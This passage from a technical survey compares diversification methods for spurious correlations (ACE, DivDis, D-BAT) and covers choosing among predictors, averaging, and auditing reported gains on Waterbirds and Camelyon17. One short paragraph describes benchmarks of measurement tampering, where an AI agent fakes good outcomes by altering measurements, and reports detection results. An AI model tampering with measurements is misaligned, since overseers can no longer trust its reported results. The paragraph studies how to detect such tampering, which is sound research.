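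Daniels and colleagues prove that a correct pair of predictors has zero ACE loss whenever the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. The D-BAT loss reaches zero for that pair only at a mix rate of 1, and the DivDis loss, when classes are balanced, only at 0.5. The proof does not show that ACE will find the correct pair, because other pairs can also have zero loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training meets the same condition.

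The proof also applies to the unlabelled set as a whole, while training uses batches. Suppose the true mix rate and the bound are both 0.1, with cows on sand and camels on grass equally common. In a batch of 64, ACE selects three photographs for each kind of disagreement. About 37% of random batches contain fewer than three cows on sand, so the loss pushes the heads to disagree on a familiar photograph. This happens less often with a bound somewhat below the true rate or a larger batch.

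### ACE, DivDis and D-BAT across mixtures

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six completely correlated datasets, including dominoes, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA and MultiNLI, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They scored each pair of heads on both the intended and the spurious labels, using test labels to match heads to features. DivDis and D-BAT each did best at the mixture that suits its loss and did worse at other mixtures. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE did best of all the methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly at lower rates.

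The result at 0.1 may matter most in practice, because neither D-BAT nor DivDis suits an unlabelled set of mostly familiar pairings. ACE's performance still depends on the mixture, since a bound that is too high for it forces errors and one that is far too low reduces accuracy.

They also trained on the original Waterbirds data, where the correlation is incomplete. Both heads learned from the bird labels alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation for worst-group accuracy.

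| Method | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is within the variation between runs. The difference in background accuracy is much larger, which shows that ACE separated the two features more cleanly. D-BAT's 60.2% is far below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported. They tuned D-BAT with labels from the shifted domain, while Daniels and colleagues tuned every method without them, which probably explains part of the gap.

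A separate test covered measurement tampering, in which an AI agent fakes a good outcome by altering the measurements. The task is to tell real good outcomes from faked ones. ACE beat DivDis and two simple baselines on both benchmarks, but it did not beat a specialised detection method.

### Setting the lower bound

The small labelled sample used to estimate the spurious ratio can also be used to set the bound. If the ratio is 0.8 in a sample of 100 photographs, the mix rate is about 0.2, with a 95% margin of error of 0.08, so a bound of 0.1 is safe. This assumes the ordinary predictor's errors come from the spurious feature. If many of the errors come from blurred or unusual photographs instead, the true mix rate is lower than this estimate.

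Daniels and colleagues also propose a way to set the bound without labels. ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, so the loss should stay roughly level as the bound rises to the true rate, then increase. One can train with a range of bounds and keep the highest one reached before the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse. The signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderate on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA. But they used the true mix rates to choose their threshold for "clearly worse", and the search requires many training runs.

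The balance between the two kinds of disagreement also matters. In the Waterbirds-CC data, one unfamiliar pairing was four times as common as the other, and in CelebA it was 49 times as common. Selecting equal numbers of each then forces errors on the rarer one. For such data, ACE can instead rank all candidates together and take the most likely disagreements of either kind. This version did better than selecting equal numbers on the three unbalanced datasets, but worse on the three balanced ones.

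ACE can fail even with the right bound, because it strengthens whatever disagreement already exists between the heads. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that this disagreement may be based on an unrelated feature, such as the lighting. They tested ACE only with two heads and two classes, and the number of possible disagreements grows quickly with more heads or classes.

### Choosing a substitute

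Real unlabelled inputs are worth collecting even when their composition is uncertain, because none of the methods that use only the training set has reliably found a second feature when the correlation is complete.

| Option | What it requires | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard training examples (SED) | A labelled training set with some exceptions to the spurious pattern and few label errors | No outside data, an incomplete correlation and a strong pretrained network |
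| Perturbed inputs | The training set and a first predictor | Tables of measurements, where a small change to one input has a clear meaning |
| Blurred inputs | The training set | Detecting unfamiliar images cheaply, or weakening a shortcut that blur removes |
| Generated images (DiffDiv) | A diffusion model stopped at the right stage, and a check that its images contain new combinations | A complete correlation and no way to collect outside images |
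| Selective disagreement (ACE) | Unlabelled inputs with some unfamiliar pairings, and a lower bound on their share | A two-class task with real unlabelled data, especially when most of it looks like the training set |

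## Selecting one predictor or combining several

Diversification leaves a practitioner with several predictors that fit the training labels about equally well. The practitioner can't rank them on held-out training data, because near-optimal predictors give almost the same answers there. Teney and colleagues trained such predictors on Camelyon17 and found that accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals was not correlated with accuracy on either of the two new hospitals. Choosing among the predictors therefore requires information from outside the training distribution, either labels or a person's knowledge of the task.

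| Option | What it needs | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Label the inputs on which predictors differ most | A few labels, collected after training | Someone must be available to label at that point |
| Label random inputs | More labels, which can be collected in advance | Many labels don't help to separate the predictors |
| Inspect heat maps | A person who knows the intended feature | Fails when the rival features occupy the same part of the image |
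| Score predictors on unlabelled inputs | Unlabelled inputs only | Unreliable when a spurious feature causes the errors |
| Average all the predictors | Nothing | Bad predictors keep their influence |

### Labelling disputed inputs

Lee and colleagues choose between DivDis heads by active querying, which means picking the inputs to label after seeing the predictions. Each unlabelled input gets the score

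$$s(x)=\sum_{i\neq j}\lvert f_i(x)-f_j(x)\rvert$$

where fᵢ(x) is the prediction of head i. Suppose two heads give a photograph probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 for "cow". The difference is 0.85, so this photograph ranks far above one on which the heads give 0.95 and 0.90. A person labels the m inputs with the highest scores, and the practitioner keeps the head that gets most of them right.

With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each disputed input. Let w be the share of disputed inputs that the better head gets right. If m is odd and the labelled inputs are a random draw from the disputed ones, the majority picks the better head with probability

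$$P=\sum_{k>m/2}\binom{m}{k}w^k(1-w)^{m-k}$$

| Share won by the better head | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Selecting the wrong head is most likely when w is close to one half, but it also reduces accuracy least there. If the heads disagree on a share d of all inputs, their accuracies differ by d(2w − 1). With d = 0.5, the gap is 10 percentage points when w is 60% and 30 points when w is 80%.

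On the dominoes that pair a digit with a vehicle, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, which is better than the table would suggest. The vehicle head was right on a little over 75% of the test pictures. If the other head used only the digit, the two disagreed on about half of the pictures, and the vehicle head was right on about three quarters of those. Labeling one of these disputed pictures at random would then identify the better head only about 75% of the time. Active querying probably did better because it favors pictures on which both heads are confident, and a confident answer about the vehicle is more likely to be correct.

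The highest-scoring inputs might also all be cows on sand, which would leave the heads untested on camels on grass. Labelling some inputs from each kind of disagreement ("cow" against "camel" and "camel" against "cow") avoids this without requiring more labels. Mislabelled or damaged photographs may also rank high, so using several labels, such as Lee and colleagues' usual 16, is safer outside a controlled dataset.

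With more heads, the score favours inputs that divide them evenly. Among four fully confident heads, a two-against-two split contains four disagreeing pairs and a three-against-one split contains three. An even split is useful because one label then counts against half of the heads. But the top m inputs may all split the heads in the same way, so the later labels add little. The practitioner can avoid this by discarding the least accurate heads after a few labels and recalculating the scores with the remaining heads. With more than two classes, every head may be wrong about an input, which wastes its label.

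### Random labels and how many are enough

Random querying labels a random sample of the shifted domain. The labels can be collected before training, and the same ones work for any set of predictors. They also give an unbiased estimate of each predictor's accuracy, which labels only on inputs where the predictors disagree do not. But labels on inputs where the predictors agree don't affect the choice between them. If two predictors disagree on half of the inputs, random querying needs about twice as many labels as sampling at random from only those inputs, and if they disagree on 5%, it needs about 20 times as many. On the dominoes, 32 random labels were enough to find the better predictor.

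In their appendix, Lee and colleagues derive a number of random labels that is always sufficient. Let Δ be the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one head's measurement is further off than this to 2exp(−mΔ²/2). Adding up these probabilities for N heads and setting the total to δ gives

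$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

If two heads differ in accuracy by 30 points and the acceptable risk of choosing the wrong one is 5%, the formula gives 98 labels. This is cautious, since about 15 random labels already achieve roughly that risk if the heads disagree on half of the inputs. With 64 heads and the same gap, the formula gives 175, so adding heads raises the number of labels relatively little. Narrowing the gap raises it much more. If the best two of 64 heads are two points apart, the formula requires about 39,000 labels, though choosing the second-best head would lose only two points of accuracy. The formula doesn't apply to active querying, because those labels are not a random sample.

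Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two other ways to use a small number of labels from the shifted domain. One was to add the labelled images, all from the minority groups, to the training set and train an ordinary network. The other was Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which trains an ordinary network and then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group. They tried 4 to 128 labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128. DivDis also needed fewer labels than the alternatives when the images it used labels for were chosen at random.

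This is plausible because DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two heads, while DFR uses them to estimate a weight for every feature in the last layer. On Waterbirds-CC, 128 extra images would make up less than 3% of an ordinary network's training set. But DivDis also trained on unlabelled images from the shifted domain, so some of its advantage comes from those rather than from better use of labels.

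The labels should come from the domain where the predictor will be used. In the Camelyon17 experiments by Teney and colleagues, the best predictor for one new hospital was typically not the best for the other. They set aside 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, and measured each predictor's accuracy on them. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the test hospital. The method needs far more than 16 labels, but producing them is still a small part of the work of labelling a training set.

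Labelled data from a validation hospital can be enough to choose a predictor when there are only a few and one is much better than the rest. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled images from the Camelyon17 validation hospital to choose between two D-BAT predictors. The chosen predictor averaged 93.1% accuracy on the test hospital, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

### Inspecting what each predictor uses

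A person who knows that the labels refer to animals may be able to choose a predictor without new labels, by looking at which parts of an image each one uses. A common tool for this is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that raised a predictor's score for a class. It uses a late convolutional layer, in which each channel is a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on that channel, adds the grids together and keeps the positive values. An input-gradient map is finer because it shows the size of the gradient at every pixel.

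Grad-CAM heat maps on a training domino showed which head used the digit and which used the vehicle. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on six more random pictures, and the maps were just as clear. Anyone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the right head from one training picture. Lee and colleagues suggest that a program could make the same comparison using existing object outlines, such as those in the ImageNet and COCO image collections. If the intended feature were an animal, for example, the program could keep the predictor whose heat map falls mostly inside the animal's outline.

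The dominoes are an easy case because the two features never overlap. In Colored-MNIST, the colour and the shape of a digit occupy the same pixels, so the maps of a colour predictor and a shape predictor could look identical. The same problem is likely on Camelyon17, where staining affects the whole tissue sample, and possible on chest X-rays, where a coarse map may not separate a thin drain from the lung behind it. Similarly, a map that highlights a cow doesn't show whether the predictor uses the cow's shape or the colour of its coat.

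Input-gradient maps are hard to interpret when they mark only isolated pixels. This happened with the collage predictors that Teney and colleagues trained without the on-manifold penalty. A person could see which block the pixels were in, but not what they represented.

For some tasks, nobody can say in advance which parts of an image a good predictor should use. Teney and colleagues give an example in which three predictors are asked whether the man to the right of a hammer is wearing glasses. Their heat maps highlight different parts of the picture, yet all three wrongly answer "yes". Teney and colleagues note that people may not be able to understand how a predictor solves the task. In such a case, heat maps can show that predictors differ without helping anyone choose between them, and labels are a safer basis for the choice.

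### Ranking predictors without labels

Researchers have developed many scores for estimating or ranking the accuracy of networks on unlabelled data. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 of them. Confidence measures how certain the individual predictions are, and dispersity measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. The most reliable score overall combines the two. It arranges a network's probabilities in a matrix P, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes, and calculates

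$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Across all the datasets tested, the rank correlation between this score and true accuracy averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On Camelyon17, with 45 networks, the correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.19 for average confidence.

Diversified predictors are harder to rank with these scores. For example, if 100 photographs pair cows and camels with grass and sand equally often, the animal predictor and the background predictor each label 50 as "cow" and 50 as "camel". If both are certain, each matrix has two singular values of √50, which sum to √200. Both predictors therefore get the maximum score of 1, although the animal predictor is right on every photograph and the background predictor on only half. DivDis's optional third loss makes such ties more likely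 because it pushes every head towards the same class frequencies. If the background is easier to recognise than the animal, the background predictor may be more confident and score higher.

The results in *ODP-Bench* support this concern. The benchmark tested ten scores on 29 shifted datasets, and the three datasets built around spurious correlations had the lowest average results. The table gives the rank correlation with accuracy for six of the ten scores. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

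| Method | What it measures | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | Share of predictions above a set confidence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Difference of confidences | Change in confidence from validation to test data | 0.83 | 0.37 | −0.75 | −0.51 |
| Nuclear norm | Confidence and spread over classes | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Dispersion score | Separation of the predicted classes in feature space | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
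| Confidence optimal transport | Distance from the validation label distribution | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.79 | 0.80 |
| Agreement | Agreement between networks | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 | −0.64 |

The values for optimal transport are probably strongly negative because, for the first three datasets, the benchmark used only the worst group as its test set, such as waterbirds on land. Every image in that group has the same label, so a perfect network predicts a single class. Those predictions are as far as possible from the mixed labels in the validation data, and the method treats that distance as a sign of poor performance. A test set with both classes would evaluate the method more fairly.

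That doesn't explain why thresholded confidence and agreement also did poorly. *ODP-Bench* tested these two and three other methods that don't need a mixture of classes on one class at a time in PACS, the collection of photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches. Their average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class. The benchmark's explanation is that a network which has learned a spurious correlation makes confident errors. For example, it may classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence.

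The dispersion score did best across these four datasets, but it may not work for DivDis heads, which share one set of features. The score would be highest for the head whose predictions separate those features most cleanly, which could be the background head.

Methods based on agreement seem even less suitable. They rely on the rate of disagreement between ordinary networks on new data, which often tracks their error rate, but a diversity loss changes the rate of disagreement directly. Suppose D-BAT has produced a background predictor and an animal predictor, and the unlabelled set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass. The two predictors disagree on every photograph, so treating disagreement as error would give both an estimated error rate of 100%, even though the animal predictor makes no errors.

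Agreement can't rank two predictors, because the rate is the same for both. Three or more can be ranked by how often each agrees with the rest, but this favours the feature that the most predictors use. If six of eight predictors use the background, those six will agree with one another and rank highest.

This is an inference, because the evidence above comes from other kinds of networks. Deng and colleagues define their ranking task for networks trained independently. *ODP-Bench* also tested four training methods meant to improve performance on shifted data, but none of them trains networks to disagree with one another. With those methods, the agreement method's rank correlation on PACS stayed between 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.91 for ordinary training.

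### When averaging helps

Averaging the predictors' probabilities avoids having to choose one. It works well when the predictors are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. For example, if three predictors are each right on 80% of inputs and make independent errors, a majority vote is right on about 90%.

Diversification often produces one good predictor and others that rely on features that no longer work. Suppose four predictors each use a different block of the collages, and only one block still matches the label. The predictor that uses that block is always right, and the other three do no better than chance. A majority vote with ties broken at random is then right on only 69% of collages. Teney and colleagues report that ordinary averaging of predictors failed completely on the collages.

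With two predictors and two classes, averaging the probabilities gives the answer of the more confident predictor. If one gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives 0.2, the average is 0.55 and the answer is "cow". A confident background predictor can therefore outweigh a less confident animal predictor on the photographs where the animal predictor is needed.

Pagliardini and colleagues report accuracy for the better of two predictors and for their average, in percent:

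| Test data | Unlabelled data for D-BAT | Ordinary, better one | Ordinary, average | D-BAT, better one | D-BAT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Test hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Another hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | Same distribution as the test | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| Office-Home | Same style as the test | 50.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
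| Office-Home | Another style | 51.7 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 54.5 |

On Camelyon17 and Waterbirds, averaging lowered D-BAT's accuracy by one to three points compared with the better predictor. On Office-Home, it raised accuracy by 1.6 and 2.8 points. Averaging ordinary networks gave similar gains there, so most of the benefit probably came from cancelling random errors rather than combining different features.

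Pagliardini and colleagues also plotted average accuracy for sets of up to five predictors. The D-BAT averages beat the ordinary ones on both Waterbirds and Office-Home, more clearly on Waterbirds, which has the stronger spurious correlation. Both curves are for averages, so they don't show that averaging beats selection. Selection can be much better when suitable labels exist. In Rubinstein and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, the best single DivDis predictor beat the average of four by about nine points in worst-group accuracy.

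Averaging is still reasonable when no labels are available, because a good predictor can help even when the others dilute its contribution. An uncertain average also signals that the predictors disagree, so the system can refer the input to a person instead of answering. The person's answers label the disputed inputs, and a few of these labels may be enough to select one predictor.

### Combining selected features in one predictor

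No single predictor in a set may use all the relevant features. One predictor might respond to a cow's head, another to its legs, and a third to grass. Teney and colleagues combine the useful predictors by training a new network on the original labels, using only selected parts of each input. They call this distillation, although the term usually means training one network to imitate another's outputs.

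1. Take each predictor's mask from the earlier training on masked images, which shows only the pixels where that predictor has the largest input gradient.
2. Choose the two predictors with the highest accuracy on labelled validation data from a shifted domain.
3. Merge their masks, so that a pixel is visible if either predictor's mask includes it.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the masked images, without any diversity penalty. Random values from other images replace the hidden pixels.
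5. Repeat with further pairs for as long as the accuracy of the combined network increases, usually two or three times.

In the cow example, merging the first two masks keeps the head and legs and replaces the grass with values from other photographs. The new network can use both parts of the animal, but grass no longer helps it predict the label. An average of the three original predictors would still include the one that responds to grass.

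The measured gains were small. On the collages, the best predictors averaged 84.8% before any combination. One round gave 84.4%, two gave 85.0% and three gave 85.4%. The procedure works best with a large initial set, such as 24 predictors, because each then tends to learn a smaller part of a block. On Camelyon17, further training and distillation together raised test accuracy from 81.6% to 82.5%, a gain within the variation between runs. Distillation still requires labels to decide which predictors to merge and when to stop.

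*Project and Probe* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines features more simply, by training a small classifier on a set of orthogonal features. In the earlier example, with one number for the background and one for the animal, the classifier has two weights. Training on a few labelled images of cows on sand and camels on grass would lower the background's weight and raise the animal's. Unlike choosing one finished predictor, this can produce a mixture, which is useful if the background is still somewhat informative in the new domain. But each additional feature adds a weight to estimate, so more features will probably require more labels.

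## Checking that the predictors differ and that the difference helps

A selected predictor can beat an ordinary network without using a different feature. It may have trained better, or its score may have been the highest of 64 by chance. Checking a claimed success therefore means first testing whether the predictors use different features, then comparing them with ordinary training.

### Equal accuracy, then different strengths

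The first check is each predictor's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. If one predictor scores 97% and another 88%, they must disagree on at least 9% of those inputs, whatever features they use. When the two scores are about equal, disagreement on other data is stronger evidence that the predictors use different features.

A well-trained predictor can score lower because the feature it uses is less reliable in the training data. Teney and colleagues point out that a blue background may identify birds more reliably than shape does in the training photographs, so a predictor that uses shape can lose some accuracy there. The loss is large on the four-block collages, where their small network reaches only 68.7% when the vehicle is the only informative block. A predictor that relies on the vehicle alone can't do much better on held-out training collages, so its accuracy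 should be compared with that of a network trained on that one feature.

The next step is to score every predictor on every test set, including sets where only one feature still matches the label and the others are random. The table shows invented results, in percent, for five cow-and-camel predictors.

| Predictor | Held-out training photographs | Only the animal matches | Only the background matches | Only the lighting matches |
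|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 51 | 96 | 50 |
| B | 96 | 95 | 51 | 50 |
| C | 88 | 51 | 87 | 50 |
| D | 97 | 73 | 74 | 50 |
| E | 96 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

A and B score well in different columns, so they use different features. C has the same profile as A but with lower scores, so it is a badly trained background predictor and adds nothing new to the set. D uses both the animal and the background. E scores 96% on familiar photographs but is at chance in each of the last three columns, so it must rely either on an unlisted feature, such as the camera, or on a combination of features that fails when any one of them is random.

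Such test sets are easy to build from collages, where this check showed that most predictors specialised in one block. For photographs, one can paste animals onto new backgrounds or collect pictures of animals in unfamiliar settings. Nobody has a full list of the features in tissue slides, so the predictors have to be compared by hospital instead. If one predictor is more accurate than another at the first hospital but less accurate at the second, the two probably use different features. Better training could explain the result just as well if the same predictor is more accurate at both.

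One predictor's lead over another also has to be larger than sampling error. When two predictors classify the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If b is the number that only the first gets right and c is the number that only the second gets right, the lead is b − c images, with a standard error of about √(b + c). With b = 30 and c = 14 on a set of 200, the lead is 16 images, or 8 percentage points, and the standard error is 6.6 images. That is fairly convincing for two predictors chosen in advance, but among 64 predictors, some pairs will show a lead of that size by chance.

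The averages that Teney and colleagues report for their 2021 method allow a rougher version of the same check. On BAR, a dataset of activity-recognition photographs, the best of 64 ordinary networks was 2.9 points above its set's average, and the best of 64 diversified networks was 2.7 points above its own set's average. The penalty raised accuracy across the set by about 2.4 points without widening the gap between the best and the average. Teney and colleagues attribute the higher average to more complex predictors happening to do better on BAR. That is possible, but better training would also produce a uniform rise. On PACS, the best predictor's lead over the average grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on art paintings and from 0.9 to 1.5 on cartoons, and hardly changed on photographs and sketches.

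### How much luck adds to the best of 64

Oracle selection means reporting the predictor that scores best on the test labels. Suppose 64 predictors all have a true accuracy of 85%, and each answers the same 200 test images with errors that are independent of the others' errors. One predictor's score then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{200}}\approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The largest of 64 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore be about 91%, six points too high. Since all 64 are equally good, choosing the winner gains nothing, and it will return to about 85% on new images.

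Real predictors share many of their errors. A photograph of a cow mostly hidden behind a fence may defeat all 64, and an unusually easy batch of images raises every score together. Neither effect helps one predictor to stand out from the rest. If ρ is the correlation between two predictors' errors, and a and n are the accuracy and the number of images, the inflation is roughly

$$2.34\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

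| Correlation between errors | Inflation of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0 |

A fair test compares the best of 64 diversified predictors with the best of 64 ordinary ones. Both sets get the same number of chances on the same images, so subtracting one best score from the other cancels most of the gain from lucky picks. Comparing with a single ordinary network would count all of that gain as an effect of the method.

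The control is fair but imperfect, because a diversity penalty is meant to make predictors err on different inputs. If it lowers ρ from 0.75 to 0.5, the best score on a test set of 200 rises by 1.2 points through luck, even when no predictor has improved. That luck would also widen the gap between the best predictor and the average. The gap didn't widen on BAR, so luck probably doesn't explain the gain there. It is cleaner to choose the predictor on one half of the labelled test images and report its accuracy on the other half. The transfer from PACS to VLCS was a stricter version of this, because the predictor was chosen on one collection and scored on another.

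Large test sets nearly remove the luck. With the 85,054 test patches of Camelyon17, the formula gives 0.3 points, though the real figure is higher because patches from the same slide resemble one another. Oracle selection is still a problem there because it requires labels from the new hospital. If half of the predictors are truly 90% accurate and half are 75% accurate, the best score will be about 90% and will hold up on new patches. But a user without those labels can only pick at random, which gives 82.5% on average.

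### The defence of oracle selection

Teney and colleagues knew this but still reported oracle scores. They argue that training a set of predictors and choosing from it are separate problems, and that the best score in the set is what an ideal selection method would achieve. That score is therefore relevant to future selection methods as well as existing ones, and they mention one, based on calibration, that appeared after they had written the paper. They add that selection in a real application would use validation data from a shifted domain, never the test set.

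They also answer the complaint that the comparison is unfair to PACS methods that return a single predictor. They reply that those methods were selected too, because methods that don't improve the test score don't get published, and most researchers look at that score before publication. They cite a review by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who withheld the shifted data from tuning and early stopping and found that every method they tested lost its advantage.

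The argument about separate problems is sound for one purpose, which is judging whether training has produced a better predictor than ordinary training does. The best score is relevant to that question, provided that the ordinary set gets the same treatment, as it did in Teney and colleagues' tests on BAR and PACS. But the best score on a finite test set is higher than ideal selection would achieve. In the example above, ideal selection gives 85% and the oracle score is 91%.

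The argument about publication is weaker because it gives a reason to think that rival scores are also too high, but not a way to tell by how much. The difference between two inflated scores still doesn't give the true gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem and recommended that every method come with its own selection rule. A user also wants to know the average accuracy of the set, which is what to expect from picking a predictor at random, and the accuracy of the predictor that a stated rule picks using separate labels.

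### Unequal data and edited benchmarks

Unlabelled images from the test domain give a method information about the data it will be tested on. Using them is reasonable if a hospital can supply unlabelled slides before the system goes into use, but the results are misleading as evidence about hospitals that have supplied none. D-BAT lost 15 points on the dominoes with vehicles when its unlabelled images no longer came from the test distribution.

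Ordinary networks are seldom trained with the unlabelled images that the diverse predictors use. A fairer baseline uses those images in some simple way. For their chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues included pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for the unlabelled images as if they were labels.

| Area under the ROC curve | All patients | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
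| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

Pseudo-labelling produced nearly all of the gain over all patients. DivDis did meaningfully better only among patients without a drain, the group that matters most here. Without the middle row, a reader would credit diversification with both effects.

The baseline should get the same labels as the diversification method, as well as the same images. If the method uses 16 labels to choose a head, the baseline should use the same 16 to choose among several ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues ran a control like this on Waterbirds-CC, and choosing between two ordinary networks barely helped.

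Editing a benchmark to make the correlation complete can change the ranking of methods. Just Train Twice was far behind DivDis on Waterbirds-CC but slightly ahead on the original Waterbirds data when both had group labels for tuning. The edited version is a good test of whether a method can find a second feature when the training set contains no exceptions to the correlation. It is a poor measure of the gain on a dataset with a few exceptions, because methods that need less compute can learn from those.

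### Auditing the Camelyon17 results

These differences are easiest to see on Camelyon17, because the shift between hospitals and the correlation both occur naturally in the data. The table lists the main diversification results on the official test hospital, in percent.

| Method | Ordinary training | Diversified | What the method trained | Source of unlabelled images | Labels used to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
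| D-BAT | 80.3 | 93.1 | Two complete ResNet-50s | Test hospital | Validation hospital |
| D-BAT | 80.3 | 88.8 | Two complete ResNet-50s | Validation hospital | Validation hospital |
| DivDis | no figure given | 90.4 | One network with several heads | Validation hospital | 16 from the shifted domain, by default |
| Gradient penalty with manifold constraint | 68.4 | 82.5 | 12 linear classifiers on frozen features | Images for the manifold model | Test hospital (oracle) |

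The two D-BAT rows make the cleanest comparison because only the unlabelled images differed between them. Pagliardini and colleagues used the same kind of network, the same labelled data and the same selection rule in both, and averaged three runs for each. Using unlabelled images from the test hospital raised the result by 4.3 points. The 88.8% figure applies to a hospital that has supplied no images. Neither result depends on oracle selection.

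The comparison with 80.3% is less controlled, since the ordinary network trained without unlabelled images. It is also hard to see how encouraging disagreement could produce a 13-point gain when its best weight was one millionth, the smallest that Pagliardini and colleagues tried. Suppose the first predictor is certain that an unlabelled patch contains tumour and the second gives tumour a probability of 99.9%. The agreement loss is 6.9, but after weighting it adds only 0.0000069 to the objective. A training patch that the second predictor gets right with 99% confidence adds 0.01, over a thousand times as much.

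Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-50, might explain part of the gain. It rescales the network's internal signals using running averages over recent inputs. If the unlabelled patches enter those averages, the second network adapts to the new hospital's staining whether or not it learns to disagree. Passing the unlabelled patches through the second network with the disagreement weight set to zero would test this conjecture. It would also provide a fair baseline, unlike the 80.3%.

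In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues had much less freedom to vary their predictors, because they trained only linear classifiers on the final features of a frozen DenseNet-121. This network was the first of ten that the benchmark's creators had trained on Camelyon17 from different seeds. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy. The independence penalty raised the best classifier to 74.6%, and restricting the gradients to the data manifold raised it to 81.6%. Further training and distillation brought it to 82.5%.

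Repeating ordinary training is not a useful control here, because linear classifiers trained on the same features end up almost identical. The spread between seeds is 0.1 points, so the best of 12 is no better than one. The ten complete networks make a better control. With ordinary classifiers they ranged from 60.2% to 78.5%, so using the test labels to pick the best network would give 78.5% without diversification. The best result after diversifying all ten was 84.3%. When both results are selected using the test labels, the gain is therefore about 6 points, less than half of the 14 in the table. The average over the ten networks rose by a similar amount, from 70.8% to 77.6%.

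The best score on the validation hospital also rose, from 84.9% to 88.4%, but usually with a different classifier. A user who gets only one classifier therefore usually can't get both of the best scores.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with other methods that use unlabelled images. The strongest of these, NoisyStudent, trains a new network on an earlier network's predictions for the unlabelled images, with random distortions added. It scored 86.7%, which is 3.7 points below DivDis, and that gap is about twice the standard deviation that either method showed between runs. Lee and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from the extended WILDS benchmark instead of rerunning the methods. They describe every method as using unlabelled target data, but the unlabelled images they used for DivDis came from the validation hospital's set. If the other methods used images from the test hospital,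 DivDis had the harder task. The table of settings has no column for Camelyon17, which makes the result harder to reproduce from the paper.

Copying baseline scores from other papers is risky on this dataset. The other four rival methods scored between 67.7% and 77.9%, all below the 80.3% that Pagliardini and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet-50 without any unlabelled images. Differences in network and training recipe evidently change scores by as much as many of the gains reported for the papers' methods.

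Lee and colleagues report 90.4%, against 82.5% for Teney and colleagues, but their method could train its feature extractor, while Teney and colleagues had to use frozen features from a mediocre network. The difference therefore doesn't support Lee and colleagues' suggestion that diversifying outputs scales better than diversifying gradients. The most comparable results across papers are 90.4% for DivDis and 88.8% for D-BAT, both with unlabelled images from the validation hospital. The 1.6-point gap is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs, so it gives no basis for ranking the two.

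### Repeat experiments and stronger encoders

Experiments by other groups give the methods some support, though mostly on other data. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the 2021 gradient penalty, with some help from Teney. On the collages, their sets of 16 networks averaged 78.2%, compared with the published 72.9%, and their sets of eight averaged 69.2%, compared with 73.7%. The main finding held, since sets of both sizes learned more than the digit. But the scores differed from the published ones by about five points, so a claimed gain of two or three points on this dataset needs to be backed by several runs.

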